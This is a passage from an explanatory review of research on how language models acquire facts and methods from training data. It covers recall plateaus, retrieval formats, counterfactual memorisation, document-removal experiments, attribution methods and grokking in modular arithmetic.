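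They also found that the network was changing during the plateau, even though its answers weren't improving. Before it can recall a birthplace, its attention layers have to learn to carry information from the name to the position where the birthplace comes next. The researchers saved the attention patterns of one network at different points in training, then trained a new network from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. The new network had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first network's plateau. Patterns from early in training, when the first network was learning only the overall frequencies, worked worse than those of an untrained network.

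The early exposures therefore helped to build a mechanism for recall that works for everybody in the population. In a further experiment, some people appeared more often than others, with the person at rank r appearing in proportion to

r^(-α)

When α is 0, everyone appears equally often. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Repeated biographies of a few well-known people seem to help the network develop the mechanism sooner, and it can then use that mechanism to learn about the rest. If language models learn in the same way, documents about famous mountains could make it easier for them to learn the height of an obscure mountain from a few mentions.

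This may also explain why OLMo didn't gain more from each exposure as pretraining went on. The earliest checkpoint Chang and colleagues used had trained on about 170 billion tokens, so it had probably already developed the means to recall these kinds of facts. The smaller model's earliest checkpoint was much less stable than the others.

Later training can make a model forget facts it has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their network on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so fine-tuning probably damaged associations stored in the MLP layers. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented the loss.

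When the network began to learn about real members of the population, it also began to give confident but wrong attributes for people it had never seen. A confident answer to a factual question therefore does not guarantee that any document stated the fact.

### Learning a fact and learning to answer

A model can store a fact well and still fail to retrieve it when the request looks unfamiliar. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, used two stages of training to separate learning a fact from learning to retrieve it. They worked mostly with Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, and with made-up countries and capitals.

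In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy saw the same capitals as statements and in four other forms: a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital. Both copies trained on the same number of tokens. In the second stage, both saw identical text about 1,000 new countries, which gave each capital in statement form about eleven times. The researchers then tested both copies on 300 of the new capitals and averaged the results over eight runs.

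| Request | Accuracy after statements only | Accuracy after five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0% | 22.7% |

When tested in statement form, both copies did equally well on the new capitals. But the copy trained only on statements could give hardly any of them when the prompt ended in a colon.

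Accuracy depended mostly on the last words of the request. In another run, the model learned capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years together. After training on statements only, its accuracy on capitals was 0.002 for "- Capital of X:" and 0.814 for "- Capital of X is". Across 16 ways of asking for a capital, accuracy rose from 0.02 when only the final word matched the training statement to 0.97 when the last four words matched. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request didn't change which forms worked.

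Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" stayed at zero even when the researchers made the second stage four times as long, which gave the model about 44 exposures per capital. Accuracy rose when the model had first practiced that kind of request on other facts. It was 64% on the new capitals after a first stage with labels that gave the wrong capitals, and 90% after a first stage about currencies. The model had learned how to respond to the form of the request, largely regardless of whether the practice answers were true or even about capitals.

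The researchers also tried using only statements in the first stage and writing 1% of the new capitals in all five forms. Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" for capitals that appeared only as statements rose from 0 to 12%. It reached 38% with 5% of the capitals in all five forms, and 74% with 20%. Rewording 5% of the capitals as other kinds of statement gave only 0.3% accuracy, so varied wording helps only if it resembles the request.

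Jang and colleagues traced much of the effect to the network's activations just before the answer. A network represents the text so far as lists of numbers, one for each position in each layer. Copying the list at the end of "The capital of X is" into the same place in the request with a colon raised accuracy from 0 to 96%. Lists from statements about a different country or about a currency worked almost as well (95% each). The replacement therefore put the network into a state from which it could produce an answer already stored in its weights, rather than supplying the capital itself.

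They produced a similar effect during learning. They trained the model on the statements as before, but just before each capital they shifted its activations towards those for other forms of request. The trained model then answered "The capital of X:" with 94% accuracy without any further intervention, compared with 2% when trained without the shift and 10% when trained with a random shift of the same size.

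If this holds for large models, they may learn a fact from a few documents that state it, and learn how to give it in reply to a particular question from many documents about other facts. The trivia list that ranked first for the Everest question could have taught the model both.

However, the experiment mainly shows that practice transfers to new facts, since "- Capital of X:" differs from a form in the first stage only by its hyphen. Transfer to new forms was much weaker, at 16.5% for "X's capital is". The effect also depends on earlier training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small open model, already got 60% right on "- Capital of X:" after training on statements only, presumably because its pretraining included many similar labels. A model trained on trillions of tokens probably won't fail on a label ending in a colon, but it may still fail on less familiar requests.

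### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Much larger models also seem to store facts that they can't always produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question that replaced its final sentence. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

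To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked it four questions without showing it the article, and it had to pass all four. Two questions followed the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them unless they could first write out intermediate text, which the researchers call thinking.

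The two standards account for some of this gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test on a well-known fact and an 80% chance on an obscure one, and that the results are independent. It will pass at least one of the two storage tests for 99% of well-known facts and 96% of obscure ones, but all four recall tests for only 66% and 41%. This is close to the pattern Calderon and colleagues report, in which well-known and obscure facts differ by a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but the different standards still make the exact size of the gap hard to interpret.

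Multiple-choice tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on these standards. The models were worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, but just as good at picking the right answer from four options. They must have stored some information about the facts but been unable to use it to produce the answers. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between storage and retrieval with their classifier.

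Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly. This is surprising because recalling a simple fact, such as the name of a band, takes no calculation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using three models whose thinking they could switch on and off and two sets of 1,000 mostly simple factual questions. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k throughout, nearly doubling it in some cases. Varied guessing can also raise pass@k when k is high, but thinking improved the accuracy of single answers too.

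Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain wasn't simply due to switching the model into its thinking mode. On the first set, accuracy fell when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

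The content of the thinking mattered more. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had written, removed statements that revealed the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. The list alone recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. When the thinking contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Thinking therefore gives documents another way to contribute to an answer they don't state. If a model writes down the heights of other Himalayan peaks before giving Everest's, the pages it learned those heights from may have helped it recall the right number. An influence score for the final answer would miss that contribution if it treated the thinking text as a fixed part of the prompt.

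## Does a fact disappear when its sources are removed?

Adding an invented fact to the training data shows how many exposures a model needs to learn it. It doesn't show whether the model would still get a real fact right without a particular document that states it, because other documents may state the same fact or make it easy to guess. Researchers have to remove documents and retrain the model to find that out.

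### Measuring what one document adds

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this test into a score. Counterfactual memorisation is how well a model predicts a document when it has trained on that document, minus how well it predicts the document when it has not:

mem(x) = E[M(model trained with x, x)] - E[M(model trained without x, x)]

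M is the model's performance on document x. E is an average over many models, each trained on a different random part of the data. Averaging evens out chance differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues adapted the definition from Feldman, who introduced it for classifiers in 2020. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses it unchanged.

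Because each model misses many documents at once, this score can pick up some of the redundancy that leave-one-out retraining hides. Suppose k documents give the height of Everest, any one of them is enough to teach it, and each training set includes every document with probability r. Let M be 1 if the model knows the height and 0 if it doesn't. A model trained with x always knows the height. A model trained without x fails only if it has also missed the other k - 1 documents, so the score is

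(1 - r)^(k - 1)

| Documents that give the height | Score if r = 0.25 | Score if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.08 | practically 0 |

The same document can therefore look essential or irrelevant, depending on how much of the other data the researchers leave out. A low score can also mean either that the fact is so common that the model learns it without x, or that it is so hard to learn that the model fails even with x.

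Feldman used the definition to argue that accurate learning can require memorisation. In many kinds of data, a few cases are very common and many more are rare, but the rare ones (the "long tail") together make up a significant share. Suppose a fifth of the questions people ask concern facts that the corpus states only once. A model that stored none of those facts could answer at most 80% of the questions correctly, apart from lucky guesses. Nothing during training shows which of the statements that appear only once will be asked about and which are errors, so storing all of them gives the best accuracy.

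A model that has learned how to solve sums such as (7 - 4) * 7 doesn't need a document containing that exact sum, so the argument doesn't apply, even if the sum appears only once in the corpus. In principle, counterfactual memorisation should be high for a fact with one source and low for a problem the model can solve with a method it has learned.

Feldman and Zhang studied the measure in image classifiers in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues then applied it to language models. They trained 400 models of about 112 million weights on each of three collections: news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models were trained with any given document and about 300 without it. M was the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

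On web pages, the models correctly predicted 44% of the tokens in their training documents and 28% in validation documents. The gap was 16 or 17 percentage points in all three collections, a rough estimate of the average score. Individual scores varied far more. A news item written entirely in capitals scored 0.65 and a recipe for pork soup 0.58, while two almost identically worded reports on stock options in different companies scored about 0.04 each. Documents with more near-duplicates had lower scores, as the formula predicts. The hardest documents, such as badly formatted text, also had low scores, because even models trained on them predicted them poorly.

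These measurements are a weak guide to facts in large models. The measured models trained on their data 60 times, whereas a large model may train on a web page once. The score also covers every token of a document, so one date or height has little effect on it.

Dai and Gifford (2026, *Nature Communications*) report that removing one image from an image generator's training data had less effect when the dataset was larger. This is consistent with redundancy, since a larger dataset is more likely to contain similar images. But they did not test text, and a larger text corpus may still state an obscure fact only once.

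### Removing every relevant document

Redundancy stops protecting a fact if researchers remove all of its sources together. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) first identified those sources by counting, for a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They searched five public text collections with a program that recognises named people, places and things, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

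The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million weights.

This correlation could arise because questions about obscure things are harder in general. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by having people answer a second set of questions with the source text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves. Accuracy also depended on the two names appearing together. When they appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the names no longer predicted accuracy.

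The researchers then trained two models with 4.8 billion weights each, one on the web collection C4 and one on C4 with some documents removed. To choose which documents to remove, they grouped trivia questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and took 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, which removed about 30% of C4.

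The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models differed little, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly either. Removing all of a fact's documents therefore reduces accuracy most for the facts that are least affected by losing a single document. Accuracy on rare facts had little room to fall at this model size, although by Feldman's argument they are the most likely to depend on one document.

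The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the matching documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Second, the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but a general decline would affect those questions too. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% missing, would have separated the effect of removing those documents from the general decline.

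### Rewriting part of a training run

Training a large model from scratch for every experiment is expensive, so Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, restart training from a saved checkpoint, change the training text that comes next, and compare the resulting model with the original.

1. Select test questions that show the behaviour of interest. For facts, they chose questions that the model first got right at the end of a particular stretch of training and continued to get right at later checkpoints.
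2. Match those questions to documents in that stretch, for example by finding documents that mention both France and Paris.
3. Replace the matching documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length, and train over the altered stretch.

They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose training text and checkpoints are public. They repeated stretches of 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 steps for the larger one, all early in training, when the models learned most of the facts.

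The first experiment used simple facts of 12 kinds, such as capitals, citizenship and ownership. Removing documents that mentioned both names, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents in a stretch, reduced accuracy on the selected facts. Accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would be from always giving the most common answer for that kind of fact. The researchers then removed every document that mentioned either name. This completely prevented the learning but meant replacing 17 to 44% of the documents. Results on all the other facts barely changed.

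School and exam questions often contain no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues removed the 1,000 documents that best matched each question. They ranked the documents using either BM25, which matches words, or DPR, which compares numerical representations of the texts. The table shows accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25 to 28%.

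| Questions | Model | Original text repeated | BM25 matches removed | DPR matches removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 90% | 76% | 86% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7 billion | 85% | 47% | 57% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 billion | 78% | 65% | 70% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 90% | 48% | 59% |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 81% | 51% | 55% |

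The original models answered every selected question correctly, but models retrained the same way on the same text answered only 78 to 90% of them correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small random differences that arise when training runs across many processors.

Questions were also selected only if the model had got them wrong at every earlier checkpoint. After training on the altered stretch, with the best BM25 matches removed, it got between 47% and 76% of them right. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the documents that looked most relevant.

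Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several reasons. The models had already been trained on relevant documents earlier in training, which the experiment left unchanged and which made up between two thirds and 95% of the training steps. A model might also connect two names through several documents that each contain only one of them. The search methods were imprecise too. GPT-5 judged that between 10% and 61% of a sample of top matches contained enough information to answer, depending on the test set and search method, and its judgments agreed only moderately with a human's. The selection of questions could also have contributed. When a model has just begun to get a question right, two answers were probably nearly tied, and almost any further training might change which one the model gives.

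Adding documents had the opposite effect. The researchers took questions that the model learned in the next stretch of training and moved the matching documents earlier in training. With BM25 matches, the larger model's accuracy rose from 14% to 54% on MMLU questions and from 12% to 59% on SciQ questions. The smaller model gained less, 8 points on MMLU and 27 on SciQ. Moving the documents didn't teach the models everything they later learned in the next stretch. The method also reduced the models' gender bias when the researchers swapped male and female pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions.

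### How much has to go

The mixed result for documents that mention both names leaves it unclear how widely to search before calling a fact absent from the data. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this with two languages in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took an English model with 572 million weights and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, from which they had removed 500 facts with varying thoroughness. They then tested the model on those facts in Persian, asking it to choose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones, such as the capitals of neighbouring countries.

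| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing only the sentences that state both parts of a fact took away about a third of that gain, and removing every sentence that names the subject took away about two thirds. Removing text at random, a control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked, did not measurably lower accuracy, so the losses came from the content of the missing text, not its amount.

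Oji and colleagues think the narrower removal left in facts that were spread across more than one sentence. If one sentence introduces Albert Einstein and the next is "He died in Princeton," neither sentence contains both names. A search for single sentences that state the fact would miss this passage, and a researcher might conclude that the model had learned the fact without a source.

The model could still have answered in Persian from what it had learned in English. Without the Persian sentences about the subjects, it answered correctly on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of the facts it didn't. For the English model with no Persian training, the two figures were nearly equal, at 27.5% and 24.1%. Some knowledge carried over from English, mainly for subjects that are very common in English text, but most did not. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy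 was close to that of the model with no Persian training.

Whether a document is necessary therefore depends on how someone asks for the fact. The model could lose a fact in Persian while still giving it in English. This limit may be less severe elsewhere, since the model was small and English and Persian use different scripts. Ruis and colleagues found a Portuguese news item among the influential documents for an English question about Everest.

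The researchers also tried replacing each sentence about a person with a neutral one that kept the name. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the empty sentences taught the model a shallow idea of the person in Persian, which displaced what it knew from English, or that so much repeated text was itself harmful.

### Facts that a model can infer

If a fact's only source is removed, a model may also still answer correctly because the rest of its knowledge makes the answer likely. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, separated such facts from those that disappear. They trained models with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles, and compared a model trained on all of them with one trained without certain articles.

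They turned sentences from the missing articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured a truth ratio, which is the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, corrected for length. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. They called facts found in several articles "shared". Facts found in only one article were "unique" if the retrained model no longer knew them and "inferred" if it still did.

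Inferred facts show that a model's answer can be independent of the only source in the corpus that states it. For example, only one article might say which country a village is in, but the names of the village and its neighbours could make the answer obvious. The threshold is generous, though. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and three wrong ones have 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.5, even though the model would pick a wrong answer. Some inferred facts may therefore be closer to reasonable guesses than to knowledge. The retrained model's own results also define the two groups, so the experiment could not have refuted a prediction that they would separate.

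The study mainly aimed to remove an article's influence from a model without retraining it. In each layer that stores facts, the model has 500 common neurons that are active for every article. Each article also uses its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 others. Facts that appear in many articles are stored in the common neurons because many articles reinforce them. A fact from only one article is stored mainly in that article's set, where other articles interfere less. When the researchers switched off an article's set and used the most similar article's set instead, the model lost the facts unique to that article but kept the shared and inferred ones, much as if it had been retrained without the article.

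Two standard methods for making an ordinary model forget an article did much worse. They damaged facts in related articles about as fast as facts found only in the target article. Some studies, including the one by Matlin and colleagues, use unlearning as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. In these studies, a fact that disappears after unlearning may have had other sources that would have preserved it if the model had never seen the article.

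### Stating a fact and changing the answer

Researchers usually choose which documents to remove by first searching for those that state the fact, but earlier results gave reason to doubt that these documents have the most influence. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark to test how well attribution methods find a fact's sources. They fine-tuned a language model on sentences from Wikipedia and selected facts that it got right only after this training. They presumed that the sentences stating such a fact were its sources.

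Each method's score was its mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the method ranks a true source first, 1/2 if the first true source comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. BM25, which doesn't use the model at all, averaged 0.78. TracIn, which compares gradients, reached 0.62 at best, even though the test was easy. Each method only had to pick the true sources out of a few hundred candidates.

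The researchers point to two causes. Questions and sources share many words, which favors BM25. The model may also have partly learned a fact in pretraining, in which case no fine-tuning sentence deserves much credit for it. Their second dataset avoids both problems by using invented facts and giving every name several spellings. On that dataset, 99.5% of the sentences TracIn ranked in its top ten were true sources, compared with 52% for BM25. Gradient methods can therefore find the source of a fact when the model could have learned it from only one place.

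Chang and colleagues, who built TrackStar, showed how much testing on only a few hundred candidates had inflated the scores of earlier methods. One of these, TRAK, scored 0.40 when choosing among about 300 distractors and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar did far better. The researchers then searched their model's whole training corpus and repeated their test of training the finished model for one more step, using the ten best passages from each search method.

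| Search method | Mean reciprocal rank for passages that state the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83% |
| Comparison of text embeddings | 0.64 | 0.54% |
| Plain product of gradients | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 2.11% |

BM25 was twice as good as TrackStar at finding statements of the fact, but one small training step on TrackStar's passages had two and a half times as much effect on the model's answer. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because the effect of such a step depends on much the same product of gradients that TrackStar uses to rank passages. The model had also already trained on the passages, so the test can't show whether the model would have failed without them.

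The content of TrackStar's top passages depended on how common the fact was. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one name. For rarer facts, more of them matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations such as those between first names and countries. For the most common facts, the share of top passages that stated the fact fell again. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to badly formed questions and partly to the model learning such facts early, so that gradients at the end of training barely reflect them.

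The two kinds of document overlap more in better models. Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and the documents TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often as the models grew and as training went on. A gap remained even for the largest model. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap when they removed examples from the benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues built.

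Chang and colleagues also searched for passages behind the largest model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. For 28.5% of these questions, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the benchmark lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor. Most of the other passages shared only part of a name with the question or the answer, which suggests that the model had pieced together a guess.

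## How do many similar problems become a method?

A model can learn a method that isn't stated in any training example, because the examples share a pattern that can't be seen in any one of them alone. Researchers first studied this closely in very small networks, which they could retrain many times on different parts of the same data.

### A table with missing entries

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of operations. One table was for addition modulo 97, where 0 comes after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. The researchers trained the network on a random part of the table and tested it on the remaining entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol without digits, so the network could work out a missing entry only from a pattern across many equations.

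In Power and colleagues' best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of solving the others until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get those right. Power and colleagues call this delayed generalisation "grokking". They chose training settings that made the delay especially long.

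Training took longer when the networks had a smaller share of the table. For a table of permutations of five objects, when the networks were training on about 25 to 30% of it, each percentage point removed made training 40 to 50% longer. For some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training equations, even when they had 95% of the table. Having many similar problems is therefore not enough if the network can't find what they have in common.

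In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on different shares of the table for addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 entries.

| Share of the table in training | Result on the other sums |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | Still wrong after 40,000 passes over the data |
| 30 to 50% | Right, but long after the training sums |
| 60% or more | Right almost as soon as the training sums |

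So the networks needed somewhere between 20 and 30% of the table to learn the method. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also uses 30% of this table, which is about 3,830 sums. But a larger table can require more examples. With a modulus of 401, networks trained on 10% of the table, about 16,000 sums, never learned the method, while those trained on 20% learned it at once.

"Never" may also mean only that training stopped too soon. In the permutation table, each percentage point removed from the training data added 40 to 50% to the training time. If the same rate applies to the modulus-113 table, going from 30% to 20% would multiply the training time by about 29 to 58. The networks trained on 30% of that table needed around 10,000 passes, so those trained on 20% might have needed several hundred thousand.

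### What the small network learned

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network added. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. An ordinary clock with 12 hours is enough to show the steps. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 7 + 8 works like this:

1. The network represents 7 as a turn of 210° and 8 as a turn of 240°. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (-0.866, -0.5) for 7 and (-0.5, -0.866) for 8.
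2. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total is cos a cos b - sin a sin b = 0.433 - 0.433 = 0. The sine of the total is sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°, or 3 o'clock.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(90° - 30° × c). The score is 1 for 3, 0.866 for 2 and 4, and -1 for 9.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than the others, so the network does the same calculation with turns of other sizes and adds up the scores. If it also uses 150° per hour, 3 gets another 1, while 2 and 4 get -0.866, which cancels their first scores. The total for 3 is then 2, and no other answer gets more than 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five sizes of turn, or frequencies, for its 113 numbers.

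The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that altered the network's output. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies, the network's loss rose sharply. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, because the rest of the output was mostly noise.

They then used the frequencies to see when the method formed. They removed the five frequencies from the output at different points in training and measured how much worse the network did on sums it had trained on. For the first 1,400 passes, the network learned those sums without using the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it increasingly depended on them, although its results on training and test sums hardly changed. From then until about pass 14,000, it discarded the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums suddenly rose.

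So the network can give the same answer to a training sum for two different reasons, and the answer alone doesn't show which. At pass 1,400, it had memorised the answer and would almost certainly have got the sum wrong without that training example. By pass 14,000, it could solve sums it had never seen, so it would probably have got this one right anyway.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the discarding of the memorised answers to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They tentatively suggest that a network needs more weight to memorise a larger table, while the rotation method needs the same amount whatever the table's size, so above some amount of data the method needs less weight than memorising. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats the outcome as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises.

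The long delay is probably not typical of how large models learn common arithmetic. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers and gave it new random numbers at every step, it improved on training and test problems at the same time. It memorised before it generalised only when they limited training to 700 examples. A web-scale corpus contains so many different sums that a model may never go through a stage of only memorising them.

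*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both the delay and the trigonometric identities in a model that generates images. But training can also produce methods other than rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same table. This can happen because the examples specify only the answers, which several methods can produce.

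### Removing one kind of arithmetic text

Lee and colleagues brought this kind of experiment closer to language models. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of half web text and half artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

- Worked examples set out a two-step problem in a fixed layout and give the result of each step.
- Primitive facts are single calculations, such as 88 * 2 = 176, that never feed into one another.
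- Verbal procedures describe both steps in sentences, such as "Start with 17. Multiply by 2 to get 34."
- Code traces write the steps as lines of a program, with the intermediate values.

Each family had the same number of tokens. The two-step problems combined addition, subtraction and multiplication in five different orders. None had an addition followed by a multiplication, because the researchers reserved that order for a test of 200 problems. One test problem was to add 45 to 7 and multiply the result by 3, which gives 156. Models trained without the arithmetic text solved none of the 200. The larger model solved all of them after a third of its training.

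To find out what the larger model had learned from, Lee and colleagues went back to a checkpoint where it solved 17 problems. They continued training on 25,600 blocks of text for eight passes, after removing 3,200 blocks. They ran each version three times.

| Blocks removed | Average number solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| All worked examples | 0 |
| All primitive facts | 126 |
| All code traces | 139 |
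| All verbal procedures | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model learned nothing further and lost even the 17 problems it could already solve. However, worked examples were the only family in the same layout as the test, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in that layout rather than the ability to calculate. A test by Lee and colleagues makes this plausible. They gave their models 783 ordinary arithmetic problems in several formats, using only numbers within the range the models had trained on. Some models got up to 99% right in symbols or in the verbal form used in training, but none got more than 2% right when the same problems were in everyday English. Testing the model trained without worked examples on problems in the verbal form would help to separate the two explanations.

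The result for primitive facts is smaller but easier to interpret. These facts don't share the test's layout and never combine two steps, yet the model solved 22 fewer problems without them. Part of that loss may come from having less arithmetic overall, since removing any of the four families reduced the share of arithmetic from 50% to 43%. But removing code traces or verbal procedures reduced it by the same amount, and the model then solved 13 to 18 more problems than it did without primitive facts. In this experiment, learning a two-step method depended partly on isolated calculations that closely resemble facts.

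The models may even have stored most of the single steps. In the smaller model's training data, each problem starts from one of 1,000 values, and each step adds or subtracts one of 99 numbers or multiplies by one of 11. That allows only 209,000 different first steps. The primitive facts came from 845,000 programs with two calculations each, so if the starting values were spread evenly, nearly every step would have appeared several times. To solve a test problem, the model had to combine steps in a new order, but it may not have needed to calculate any step it hadn't seen.

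The models' failures are further evidence of this. They had trained on addition and subtraction problems whose second number had at most two digits, and none got more than 0.5% right with three-digit numbers. They had trained on multipliers up to 12 and got at most 4% right with a multiplier of 16. The exception was the largest model, which had trained on starting values up to 2,999 and solved 95 of 200 multiplications of four-digit numbers. Only 49 of the 200 started within that range, so at least 46 of its correct answers were to problems with starting values above 2,999.

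### Families of examples and single examples

Lee and colleagues also scored individual blocks of 512 tokens with MAGIC, which differentiates through the training process. Over a full training run of the smaller model, the numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the size of the numbers prevented this, but the scores still predicted the results of retraining little better than chance, with linear datamodeling scores (LDS) of 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

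The scores were much more accurate over short stretches of training. The researchers trained the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and scored only the blocks in those steps. The median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to -0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps. A score can therefore accurately measure a block of arithmetic's effect over the next hundred steps but be useless for estimating its contribution over the whole of training.

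Even the accurate scores applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues used the same blocks but changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the correlation between the rankings ranged from -0.01 to 0.09. A block that helped a lot in one run was hardly more likely than any other to help in another.

The pattern across families did carry over. Worked examples and primitive facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as their share of the training data would suggest, and they were just as common among the most harmful 5%. A typical block from these families strongly helped or hurt the result, but the average effect was close to zero. Web text had little effect either way until the model had nearly mastered the problems.

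The correlation between the rankings should be low if a method comes from many interchangeable examples. If every worked example is about equally useful in the long run, differences between their scores will mostly reflect chance, such as what the model saw just before each one. Removing the whole family of examples would still be disastrous, as it was. But the low correlation doesn't establish that methods differ from facts, because Lee and colleagues tested only arithmetic, and the rankings from the two Command R models hardly agreed on facts either.

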